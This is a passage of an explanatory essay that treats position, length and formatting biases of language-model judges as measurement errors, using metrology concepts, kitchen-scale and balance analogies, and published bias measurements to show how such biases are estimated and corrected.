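# Treating the biases of language-model judges as correctable instrument errors

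## What language-model judges do and what metrology requires of a correction

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes an answer to a prompt. People who build or buy these models need to know how good the answers are, but human graders are slow and expensive. Since about 2023, many have therefore used another language model to grade the answers. The grading model is called the *judge*, and the model whose answers it grades is the *evaluated model*.

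Language-model judges make mistakes, some of them consistently. When an instrument has this kind of error, metrology, the science of measurement, requires its users to estimate the error, correct for it, and state the uncertainty of the correction. How far these rules apply to language-model judges is an open question.

### Two ways of judging, four biases

In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. For example, if the question is why the sky is blue, answer A might be that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, and answer B that the sky reflects the sea. The prompt instructs the judge to reply "A", "B" or "tie", and a sound judge replies "A". An evaluated model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins over a few hundred questions.

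In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer at a time. Asked to rate the accuracy of the answer about the sea from 1 to 10, it might return a 2. Many developers instead ask for "correct" or "incorrect" and report the share of answers judged correct.

Four biases appear in both research and practice. Position bias is a judge's preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer (sometimes shorter) answers beyond what their quality warrants. Style bias is the same kind of preference for formatting or tone, such as bullet points or a confident manner. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than their quality warrants.

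In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described position and length bias in the paper that introduced the MT-Bench question set, and raised the possibility of self-preference. The same year, Wang and colleagues showed that swapping two answers in the prompt could change which model came out ahead. Researchers turned to formatting bias somewhat later. The bias sizes in those papers apply to the judges of that time, and current judges need new measurements.

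### The quantity and its error

The terms in this section come from two documents by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) is a dictionary, reprinted by a member of the committee, the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) is a manual that metrologists call the GUM, after its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*. Both were published more than a decade before language models were used as judges, so every application to judges below is an analogy.

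The dictionary defines the *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". For a judge, the measurand might be the share of answers that qualified people would call correct, or the share of comparisons in which they would prefer the evaluated model's answer. The share of answers that the judge labels correct is instead the *indication*, metrologists' term for the number on the instrument's display.

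The measurand needs a precise definition. OIML uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in a measurand's definition, and in practice no measurement of that measurand can have less uncertainty than this. "The share of helpful answers" has a good deal of definitional uncertainty, whichever judge is used, because it doesn't specify who needs the help or for what.

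Scores from 1 to 10 are also hard to correct because they seem much closer to what the dictionary calls *ordinal* quantities, such as a patient's abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five, than to weights in grams. Ordinal values can be ranked, but the differences between them have no physical meaning. Subtracting half a point from every mark assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9, and someone has to check that assumption. A share of correct answers avoids this problem because it is based on counting.

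The *error* of a measurement is the measured value minus a *reference value*. For a systematic error, the reference can be a true value (which nobody knows in practice), the measured value of a standard with negligible uncertainty, or a value fixed by agreement. For judges, it is usually a set of human labels, which are imperfect, or of verified answers, such as known solutions to mathematics problems.

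*Random error* varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, while *systematic error*, in OIML's wording, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". In metrology, *bias* means the estimate of a systematic error. A figure such as "four percentage points of position bias" is therefore an estimate from one dataset, and another dataset would give a somewhat different figure.

### A kitchen scale that reads 20 g high

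A kitchen scale that reads 20 g too high might show 523 g, then 518 g, then 520 g for the same 500 g of flour. The scatter is random error, and averaging reduces it. If single readings have a standard deviation of 3 g, the mean of nine readings has a standard deviation of 1 g, and the mean of 900 has a standard deviation of 0.1 g. Both means are still centred on 520 g. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) explains that repetition cannot reduce a systematic error, because every repetition contains it.

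The same happens with judges, where the usual remedy for a noisy result is to ask more questions. Suppose an evaluated model wins 58% of 500 comparisons, but the judge's biases account for five percentage points, so the correct figure is 53%. The standard error is 2.2 points, and an interval of two standard errors either way runs from 53.6% to 62.4%. With 50,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.2 points and the interval runs from 57.6% to 58.4%. The extra data make the wrong result look certain, even though the correct figure is now far outside the interval.

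Subtracting 20 g does help the cook. But somebody had to find the 20 g. Suppose the cook borrowed a 500 g reference weight, itself good to 1 g (one standard deviation), and weighed it nine times with a mean of 520 g. That mean has its own scatter of 1 g. The two doubts are independent, so they combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 g

The correction is 20 g with a standard uncertainty of 1.4 g. A single corrected weighing of flour has an uncertainty of √(3² + 1.4²), about 3.3 g. If the cook weighs the flour 900 times and averages the results, the first term nearly vanishes and about 1.4 g remains. To reduce that, the cook would have to weigh the reference weight more often or borrow a better one. Similarly, reducing the uncertainty in a judge's correction requires more or better human labels, and more verdicts on unlabelled answers are no substitute.

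*Uncertainty* in this sense is the spread of values that the available information allows for the measurand. It differs from the error, which nobody knows exactly, and from the bias. The scale has a bias of 20 g, but the uncertainty of the correction for that bias is 1.4 g.

The example also separates three activities that people easily confuse.

- *Calibration* has two steps in OIML's definition. The first establishes how the instrument's indications relate to reference values, with the uncertainties of both; the second uses that relation to turn an indication into a result. (Machine-learning researchers also call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which is a different matter.)
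- *Correction* compensates for an estimated systematic effect. It changes the result and leaves the scale as it was.
- *Adjustment* changes the instrument, as when the cook turns a screw until the display shows 500 g. Afterwards the cook must usually calibrate the scale again. Rewriting a judge's prompt or training the judge further is an adjustment, and the old error estimates lapse with it.

### The rule on known errors

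In the GUM, JCGM assumes that anyone who properly reports a result has corrected it for all recognised significant systematic effects, and that the people involved have made every effort to identify such effects. The correction's uncertainty then goes into the uncertainty of the result, and may be left out only where its contribution is insignificant.

Whether an error is "significant" depends on the accuracy the task requires. A twenty-gram error matters when baking bread but not when weighing a suitcase. A judge's bias of two percentage points can decide a comparison between models one point apart, but it will hardly affect one between models thirty points apart.

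EA (2022), in rules that bind the accreditation bodies among its members, requires calibration laboratories to base their calculations on best estimates corrected for all significant effects. Otherwise, the laboratories must enter the corrections as separate quantities, each with its own uncertainty. The dictionary notes that people sometimes leave an estimated effect uncorrected and enlarge the stated uncertainty instead, which has its own drawbacks.

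### An error need not be constant

The definition of systematic error includes errors that vary predictably. If a kitchen scale reads 4% high, it is off by 20 g at 500 g and by 40 g at 1 kg, so the cook divides the reading by 1.04 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. According to OIML, a correction can be an amount to add, a factor, or an entry in a table.

One of the dictionary's examples is a steel rod. The measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C and the rod has expanded. Anyone who knows the room's temperature and how much steel expands per degree can calculate the length at 20 °C from the measured length. The size of the correction varies with the temperature, but this isn't a problem if there is a thermometer in the room. Without one, the expansion appears as unexplained variation from day to day. For a judge, the counterpart of the thermometer is a record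 of which answer came first, how long each answer was, what the task was, and which model wrote each answer.

Temperature also illustrates a difference between the biases. OIML defines an *influence quantity* as a condition that affects only the relation between the indication and the result, and not the measured quantity. The temperature of the micrometer used to measure a rod is one example. The temperature of the rod is harder to classify because it can be part of the definition of the measurand. An answer's position in the prompt is like the micrometer's temperature, because moving an answer from second place to first does not make it better. Length is more like the rod's temperature. Readers sometimes want the longer answer because it contains more of what they asked for, so a correction that removed every effect of length would remove part of the quality along with the bias. The same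 applies to formatting, and to a judge's preference for its own answers when they really are better than its rivals'.

### Four tests for a correction

Applying these definitions and the GUM's rule to language-model judges gives four tests for any proposed correction, though neither JCGM document lists them in this form.

1. The bias is estimated against a reference. A disagreement between two judges shows that at least one of them errs, but leaves open which one and by how much.
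2. The bias is constant, or it varies predictably with conditions that the user knows. A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for each evaluated model, if the judge is too generous to one and too harsh to another.
3. The correction comes with a stated uncertainty, and this goes into the uncertainty of the final score. For a correction from 100 human labels the third test matters a great deal; from 100,000 it may hardly matter.
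4. The conditions of use match those of calibration. Instruments have *rated operating conditions*, usually ranges of values for the measured quantity and for whatever influences it, and they perform as designed only within them. OIML gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water that a laboratory may also validate for human serum. The second validation is separate work. A judge that someone has calibrated on short factual answers in English is in the position of the nitrogen procedure when it meets its first legal memorandum.

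The second and fourth tests overlap. A bias that differs between tasks can pass both if the user has estimated it separately for each task, but fails if the user has only one estimate for all tasks.

### An error that a national laboratory missed for 14 years

Systematic errors can escape control in physical metrology as well as in language-model judges. *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (Giblin, Fletcher and Porter, 2025) describes how the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the United Kingdom's measurement institute, issued wrong calibrations of two kinds of electrical resistor for 14 years, until 2015.

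The resistors had nominal values of 100 million and 1,000 million ohms, and NPL compared each with a known resistor of 10 million ohms. The leads and switch contacts in the circuit added 5 to 10 ohms to the known side, and a voltmeter recorded the signal needed to cancel their effect. The analysis software used that signal incorrectly, which made most values too low by between 0.5 and 1 part per million. For the 100-million-ohm resistor, NPL's certificates quoted an uncertainty of 0.4 parts per million, which was smaller than the error it was supposed to cover.

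An international comparison of twenty-one laboratories in 2006 did not reveal the fault. NPL's result for the larger resistor agreed with the others, but the uncertainty of that agreement was about 4 parts per million, several times the size of the error. Even a perfect measurement by NPL would not have reduced the uncertainty much, because the other laboratories' measurements were too imprecise. Checks on language-model judges have a similar limit. When a share near one half is estimated from fifty human labels, the standard deviation is about seven percentage points, so a check of that size will miss a three-point bias more often than not.

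NPL discovered the error through a side project. PTB, its German counterpart, had built an unusually stable current amplifier and sent it to NPL to see whether it survived transport. NPL's readings were about 1.5 parts per million below PTB's on both of the amplifier's channels, which are electrically independent. The amplifier could be at fault only if both channels had shifted down on the way to Britain and back up on the way home. NPL's staff suspected their own equipment instead and found the mistake within days. Measurements had occasionally been off by more than 10 parts per million before, and the staff had reset the switches and started again. Giblin and colleagues concede that following up any of those readings could have exposed the error years earlier.

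The fault affected 93 calibrations for 17 customers, none of whom reported serious consequences. The error varied because the resistance of the switch contacts changed from one measurement to the next. NPL could still correct every certificate individually because the raw files were intact and contained the voltmeter signal for each measurement. The staff repaired the software and ran it again. Correcting a judge's past scores in this way requires equivalent records of the individual verdicts, the order of the answers, the exact prompt and the version of the judge.

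## Measuring and cancelling position bias

Position bias is the easiest of the four biases to remove, because whoever runs the judge also chooses the order of the answers. If swapping two answers systematically shifts the verdicts, the order must be the cause, and showing this requires no human labels.

### Exchanging the loads on a balance

Two-pan balances have a similar fault. If the left arm is slightly longer than the right, anything in the left pan seems too heavy. *Recommended Standard Operations Procedure for Weighing by Transposition*, from the US measurement institute NIST, describes the remedy. The technician compares the test weight with a standard weight, swaps them, and compares them again. The unequal arms make the test weight seem too heavy in one weighing and the standard seem too heavy in the other, so the error cancels even if its size is unknown.

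Suppose a balance's left arm is 1% longer than its right, and a cook uses it to weigh 500 g of flour. Balancing the pans takes 505 g with the flour on the left and 495.05 g with the flour on the right. The square root of 505 × 495.05 is 500 g, the true mass, while the ordinary average is 500.025 g. Unequal arms multiply or divide the reading by the same factor, so multiplying the two readings cancels the error exactly, while adding them cancels it only approximately. Position bias in language-model judges behaves the same way.

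Exchanging the loads leaves other errors in place. In NIST's worked example from 1986, the correction for a 1,000 lb weight is 0.0159 lb, with an uncertainty of 0.0092 lb from the scatter of the balance and doubt about the standard. A single exchange also doesn't correct for drift, the slow change of a balance between readings. NIST's *Weighing by Double Substitution Using an Equal-Arm Balance* prescribes a longer sequence of weighings that cancels both steady drift and the inequality of the arms. A judge can also change between readings if its provider updates the model, so it is safer to run both orders of a pair close together than to run one order for all pairs this month and the other next month.

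### Flip rate, first-position preference and repeat consistency

To measure position bias, the user presents each pair of answers in both orders, repeats each order several times with an identical prompt, and records which answer won and its position.

- The *flip rate* is the share of pairs for which the verdict on the answers changes after the swap.
- The *signed first-position preference* is the share of verdicts that go to the first answer, minus one half. A negative value means that the judge favours the second.
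- *Repeat consistency* is how often the judge returns the same verdict when neither the prompt nor the order has changed.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, once in each order, with no ties. It picks the same answer both times for 80 pairs, the first position both times for 15, and the second position both times for 5. The flip rate is 20%. The first position wins 110 of the 200 verdicts, or 55%, so the signed preference is +0.05. If the 20 flips had split evenly between the two positions, the signed preference would have been zero with the same flip rate. The signed preference can therefore be near zero even when many verdicts depend on the order. Without ties, its size is at most half the flip rate.

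The flip rate has the opposite weakness, because it also counts noise. A judge that picks answer A 70% of the time in either order has no position bias, yet two independent verdicts from it disagree 42% of the time. If a judge's verdicts don't depend on the order, its flip rate cannot exceed 50% with two options, or 67% if it may also declare a tie, no matter how noisy it is. On 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports flip rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Noise alone cannot explain the Llama figure, but interpreting the other two requires repeated verdicts in the same order.

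To estimate how many repeats a judge needs, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 questions, using pairs of answers deliberately close in quality. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same question. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a minority of questions caused most of the instability. A majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-repeat verdict with 95% probability. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so position may account for some of the changes in verdict. Running each order a fixed number of times and keeping the two sets of results separate avoids this ambiguity.

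Neither repeat consistency nor flip rate measures whether the verdicts are right. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score perfectly on all three figures.

### The arithmetic of swapping

Probabilities are awkward for calculating a position effect because they cannot go above 1. An effect that lifts a probability from 50% to 70% has far less room to lift one that is already at 95%. Statisticians often work instead with the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds:

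logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 have logits of about 1.1 and −1.1. A simple model of position bias adds a constant b to the logit of whichever answer comes first. If d is the judge's preference for answer A over answer B without any position effect, then:

A first: logit P(A) = d + b

A second: logit P(A) = d − b

With a true preference of 0.3 and a position effect of 0.8, the figures are as follows.

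| | Logit | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 1.1 | 0.750 |
| A second | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Mean of the two orders | 0.3 | 0.564 |
| Without position bias | 0.3 | 0.574 |

The mean of the logits is 0.3 whatever the value of b, because b is added to one logit and subtracted from the other. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, so this step corresponds to the square root in the flour example. Half the difference between the logits, (1.1 + 0.5) / 2, also gives the position effect, 0.8.

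The mean of the probabilities is 0.564, one percentage point too low. In this model the mean is always too close to one half, and the error grows with the position effect. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates an effect of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, where the minus sign means that the judge favours the answer shown second. In the model above, an effect of that size would turn the preference of 0.3 into probabilities of 0.11 and 0.93. Their mean is 0.524, so A's lead over one half shrinks from 7.4 percentage points to 2.4. A still comes out ahead, which is enough for many purposes, but not for measuring how much better A is.

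The same shrinkage can mislead people who compare judges, because a judge with a strong position bias can look like one whose verdicts hardly depend on quality. *OSCAR* (2026) fits a sensitivity for each judge, which describes how strongly its verdicts respond to differences between the answers. When the statistical model omits position, the fitted sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect rises from 0 to 4, but it stays at 1 when the model includes a position term.

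Working with logits requires probabilities, and a single verdict of "A" does not provide one. Some providers report the probability that the model assigned to each possible verdict. Otherwise the user has to estimate it by repeating the comparison, but if every repeat gives the same verdict, the estimated logit is infinite. Fitting all the pairs together eases this problem. *DIAL* (2026) does this with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and predicts each verdict from the difference between two scores. *DIAL* adds one order effect per judge to the model, just as statisticians add a term for home advantage in sport. It then uses the fitted scores in later steps instead of averaged probabilities.

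All of this assumes that the position effect is constant on the logit scale. Even if it isn't, averaging over both orders of two answers gives the same result whichever answer comes first, but with three or more answers the average can still depend on the starting order. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) rotates a list of options so that each occupies every place once, and averages the logarithms of their probabilities. Reversing the list still changed the result for 13.8% of the items in one dataset and 18.3% in another. Rotation does not vary which options are neighbours, and the options influence each other inside the prompt.

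### When the two orders disagree

Many users ignore the probabilities and call a pair a tie if the two orders produce different winners. In the example with 0.3 and 0.8, the judge picks A in both orders 28% of the time, picks B in both 16% of the time, and contradicts itself in the remaining 56%. If each tie counts as half a win, A's share is again 0.564, the same as the mean of the probabilities, so this method works as well as averaging them for estimating an overall win rate.

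Recording a tie whenever the two orders give different verdicts loses a lot of information about individual pairs. If the judge always returns its most probable verdict, it picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, so the preference of 0.3 is recorded as a tie. The same happens to every other preference smaller than 0.8 in either direction. Discarding the ties makes things worse, because A wins 65% of the remaining pairs, well above the correct 57%.

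*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the tie rule with five judges on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The rule lowered every judge's agreement with the reference labels, by between 1.5 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 11.1 points (GPT-4o). Part of the drop comes from the scoring. When a judge picks a different winner in each order, one of the two verdicts is correct, so judging the pair once in a random order would be right half the time, whereas the tie rule is always marked wrong.

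On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, agreement with people rose for all five judges, by up to 4.7 points, although only Flash's gain was statistically significant. People had called 24% of those pairs ties, but before swapping, four of the five judges called only 3% or 4% ties. Any rule that produced more ties therefore had a good chance of raising agreement. The swapping rule suits data in which real ties are common.

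### Twenty-one judges in both orders

The largest set of measurements comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges by nine providers. To measure position bias, they used the 2,391 MT-Bench pairs in both orders and reported the absolute difference between the first answer's share of wins and one half. The values ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a value of 0.125.

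Seventeen of the judges also judged every pair three to five times on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items with objectively correct answers. The table shows a selection. Repeat agreement is measured on MT-Bench with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when all repeats match.

| Judge | Position bias | Repeat agreement | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
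|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen and Flash are the only judges with both repeat agreement above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. They are consistent but biased, like the kitchen scale that reads 20 g high. MiniMax's flip rate on MT-Bench is almost as high as Qwen's, but its repeats agree less often and it has little position bias, so more of its flips are probably noise.

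The position-bias column needs some caution because nine of the 17 judges have values above half their flip rate, which is the maximum possible without ties. Qwen's value of 0.192 is about twice the maximum for its flip rate of 18.9%. Ties are one possible explanation, because the MT-Bench format allows them and the measure does not count them as wins for the first answer. If an unbiased judge called 20% of comparisons ties, each position would win 40% of comparisons and the judge would score 0.10 on this measure. The finding about Qwen does not depend on this column, because its verdict hardly ever changes when it judges the same prompt again, but changes nearly one time in five when the answers are swapped.

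The judges' settings also matter. Norman and colleagues ran all the judges at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in their output, and switched off or restricted the step-by-step reasoning that many of these models can do before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a reasoning budget of 128 tokens (word fragments) while Flash had none, so some of the contrast between them may come from this difference in settings. The researchers had predicted a position bias below 0.05 for three models designed to reason, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction. They do not claim that the results hold with reasoning switched on.

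### Two values for Gemini 2.5 Flash

Soumik, by contrast, found a position bias of at most 0.04 in the five judges he tested, including Flash, and called it negligible.

His test used 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed the judges to declare a tie. A judge with position bias could pass this test by recognising that the two texts were the same. Norman and colleagues used different answers, often close in quality, and the judge had to pick one. Under those conditions, the order of the answers can change the verdict.

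The two scores also have different scales. Soumik subtracts the second position's share of verdicts from the first's. If there are no ties, that difference is twice the first share's distance from one half, so Flash's 0.125 would become 0.25 on his scale, which makes the gap between the studies even wider. Ties shrink Soumik's difference towards zero but may push the score of Norman and colleagues away from zero. Soumik also ran his experiments between April and June 2025, and the name "Gemini 2.5 Flash" may have referred to a different version of the model by the following spring.

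Soumik's own results on real answers narrow the disagreement. On the 400 MT-Bench pairs, Flash declared 17 ties in a single order, and the tie rule raised the number to 51. If the single-order run supplied one of the two verdicts, the order changed the outcome for between 34 and 51 pairs, or roughly 9% to 13%. Norman and colleagues report a flip rate of 12.2%, which is within that range. Both studies are consistent with Flash changing about one verdict in ten when the answers change order. Soumik calls this position sensitivity, as distinct from position bias, and the low score on identical answers predicts it poorly.

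### Close answers and different tasks

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges* (the same title as Soumik's paper), studied what position bias depends on, using 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 judgments. Their judges are now old, but no other study here covers as wide a range of tasks. They report *position consistency*, which is one minus the flip rate, and a *preference fairness* score that runs from −1 (the judge always prefers the first answer) to +1 (it always prefers the second).

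On MT-Bench, position consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Consistency was lower when the evaluated models were close in quality. The logit model predicts this even for a constant position effect, because the order can only reverse a verdict when the preference between the answers is small. A flip rate that changes with the quality gap therefore does not show that the underlying bias has changed. Part of the relationship also follows from how the quality gap was defined. Shi and colleagues inferred it from the judges' own win rates and counted inconsistent pairs as ties, so frequent flips push the estimated gap towards zero.

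The direction of the bias is a bigger problem for a fixed correction because it can change between benchmarks. GPT-4's fairness score was 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score went from 0.01 to 0.22, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 0.18 to 0.75. The judges could declare ties only on DevBench, which may explain some of the change.

The same judge can favour different positions on different material. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of its judges favoured the first position, and Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini did so on 21 of 29 questions. On the summaries in *BayesJudge*, however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in 273 of the 329 pairs where its verdict changed with the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such pairs, but Norman and colleagues measured Haiku's position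 bias on MT-Bench at only 0.041.

A position effect estimated on one task is a poor correction for another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no position bias on MT-Bench but favored the response shown second on DevBench, so a correction estimated on MT-Bench would have missed that preference. Judging every pair in both orders avoids this problem, because each pair supplies its own correction and the bias doesn't have to be the same across tasks.

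Judging each pair in both orders takes two calls per comparison. If that is too expensive, the user can put each pair in a random order and call the judge once. On average, the win rate equals the mean over both orders, so position bias no longer favours either evaluated model. Individual verdicts are still biased, and the win rate has more random error than if the judge had seen the same pairs in both orders.

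## Measuring and correcting length and formatting bias

Swapping the order of two answers isolates position bias, but there is no equivalent test for length or formatting. Length and formatting can also make an answer better, so a judge that favours long or heavily formatted answers is not necessarily biased.

Researchers measure these biases in two ways. One is to build pairs of answers that differ only in length or only in formatting, although such pairs may not resemble the answers a judge normally sees. The other is to use regression on ordinary answers to estimate how length and formatting affect the verdict. However, longer answers are often more complete, which makes the effect of length hard to separate from the effect of completeness.

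### Pairs that differ only in length or formatting

Soumik used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write both kinds of pairs. For length, it expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178, without adding facts. For formatting, it wrote 50 answers twice, once in plain prose and once in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer (or markdown) answer minus the share for the other answer, so it runs from −1 to +1.

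| Judge | Length bias | Style bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Applying the same length penalty to all five judges, equal to their average length bias of 0.18, would leave Llama with a bias of +0.26 and move Claude's from −0.12 to −0.30. The penalty has the wrong sign for Claude and GPT-4o, so each judge needs its own estimate.

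Those estimates are rough. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a score can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 is compatible with no length bias. When Soumik asked Claude to reason step by step before its verdict, the score changed to +0.06. But the gap between Claude and Llama is about three standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance.

A tie may also be the wrong reference for the length pairs. If padding makes an answer worse, a good judge should prefer the short version, so a slightly negative score is not an error. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs, each containing a complete answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 182. The judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also score 100%, so this result is weak evidence about Llama or Gemini. It is more informative about Claude, which chose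 the complete answer every time but did not reward padding.

Soumik's paper also shows how easily the scoring can go wrong. An earlier analysis scored verdicts by position, but in 16 of the 50 length pairs the longer answer was not in the expected position. One passage in the revised paper still contains the claim that all five judges prefer shorter answers. The table above uses the revised scores, for which Soumik checked which answer was longer.

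### Two human readers as a baseline

The style scores average both orders of each pair, so position cannot explain them, but they vary widely by topic. Claude's style bias was +1.00 for mathematics and factual questions and zero for creative writing, while GPT-4o's ranged from +0.40 for factual questions to −0.45 for creative writing. Subtracting Claude's average of 0.68 on every topic would penalise markdown in stories, where Claude showed no preference for it. Each topic had only ten pairs, so the individual values are uncertain, but all five judges had their lowest style bias on creative writing.

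Markdown might really make technical answers easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs, in random order, and chose the version they would rather use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

If the goal is to predict what people prefer, the bias is how much more often the judge picks markdown than people do. For Gemini Pro that is 40 percentage points, not the 47 points between 50% and 97%. GPT-4o has no excess to correct. Llama's 17-point excess probably understates its bias, because Llama called about a quarter of the pairs ties and people called none. When Llama did pick a winner, it picked markdown in 22 of 23 pairs.

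Two readers are a very small baseline. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, and Soumik puts the uncertainty of the human figure, 57%, at about 13 points either way. The judges' percentages also appear to come from a single order, with markdown always first. Llama's style score was +0.70 on these 30 pairs, compared with +0.40 on the full set in both orders, so some of its excess may be position bias. Even so, the two Gemini judges differ from the readers by much more than the uncertainty in the human figure.

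### The length-controlled win rate

Regression does not require special pairs. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval was a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against those of a fixed baseline, which was also GPT-4 Turbo. The models are old, but the method is still the template for later corrections.

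Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They began by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For evaluated model m, baseline b and instruction x:

P(m wins on x) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

The logistic function turns a logit back into a probability: logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The three terms inside the brackets have the following roles.

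- θ_m − θ_b is the model term. It is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline.
- φ · tanh(ΔL / s) is the length term. ΔL is the length of the evaluated model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ, which the researchers estimate separately for each evaluated model, is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh flattens out for large values, so going from very long to extremely long makes almost no difference.
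- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x is the instruction term. γ_x describes how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients describe how much that difficulty matters for each model. A baseline that is weak at coding, for example, loses more often on coding questions, whatever the length of the answers.

Next, they set ΔL to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions:

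Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

For example, an evaluated model might be exactly as good as the baseline, with φ = 0.8 and the instruction term ignored. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the model wins 65% of the time. If its answer is three standard deviations longer, the model wins 69% of the time. Without the length term, the win rate is 50% in both cases.

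The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the evaluated model and the baseline changes a score of 30% to 70%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not preserve these properties.

The regression estimates φ from differences between instructions, so the length gap has to vary. If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the length term would be constant, and no amount of data could separate it from the model term. The problem is milder when a model's answers are nearly always much longer, but the corrected win rate still describes answers of equal length, and the data contain very few of those from that model. The user is then applying the correction outside the range of its calibration.

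### Asking models to be brief or wordy

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely as possible, normally, or with as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in percent for four of the models, with the raw figure before each arrow and the corrected figure after it.

| Evaluated model | Brief | Normal | Wordy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
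| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction shrank the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's brief and wordy scores from 41 percentage points to 10, and almost eliminated Mixtral's. Claude's gap fell only from 15 points to 12. GPT-3.5's grew slightly, although the ratio of its wordy score to its brief score fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

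The correction also changed the ranking. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were on average just over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. A Mistral model with answers 28% longer than the baseline's fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

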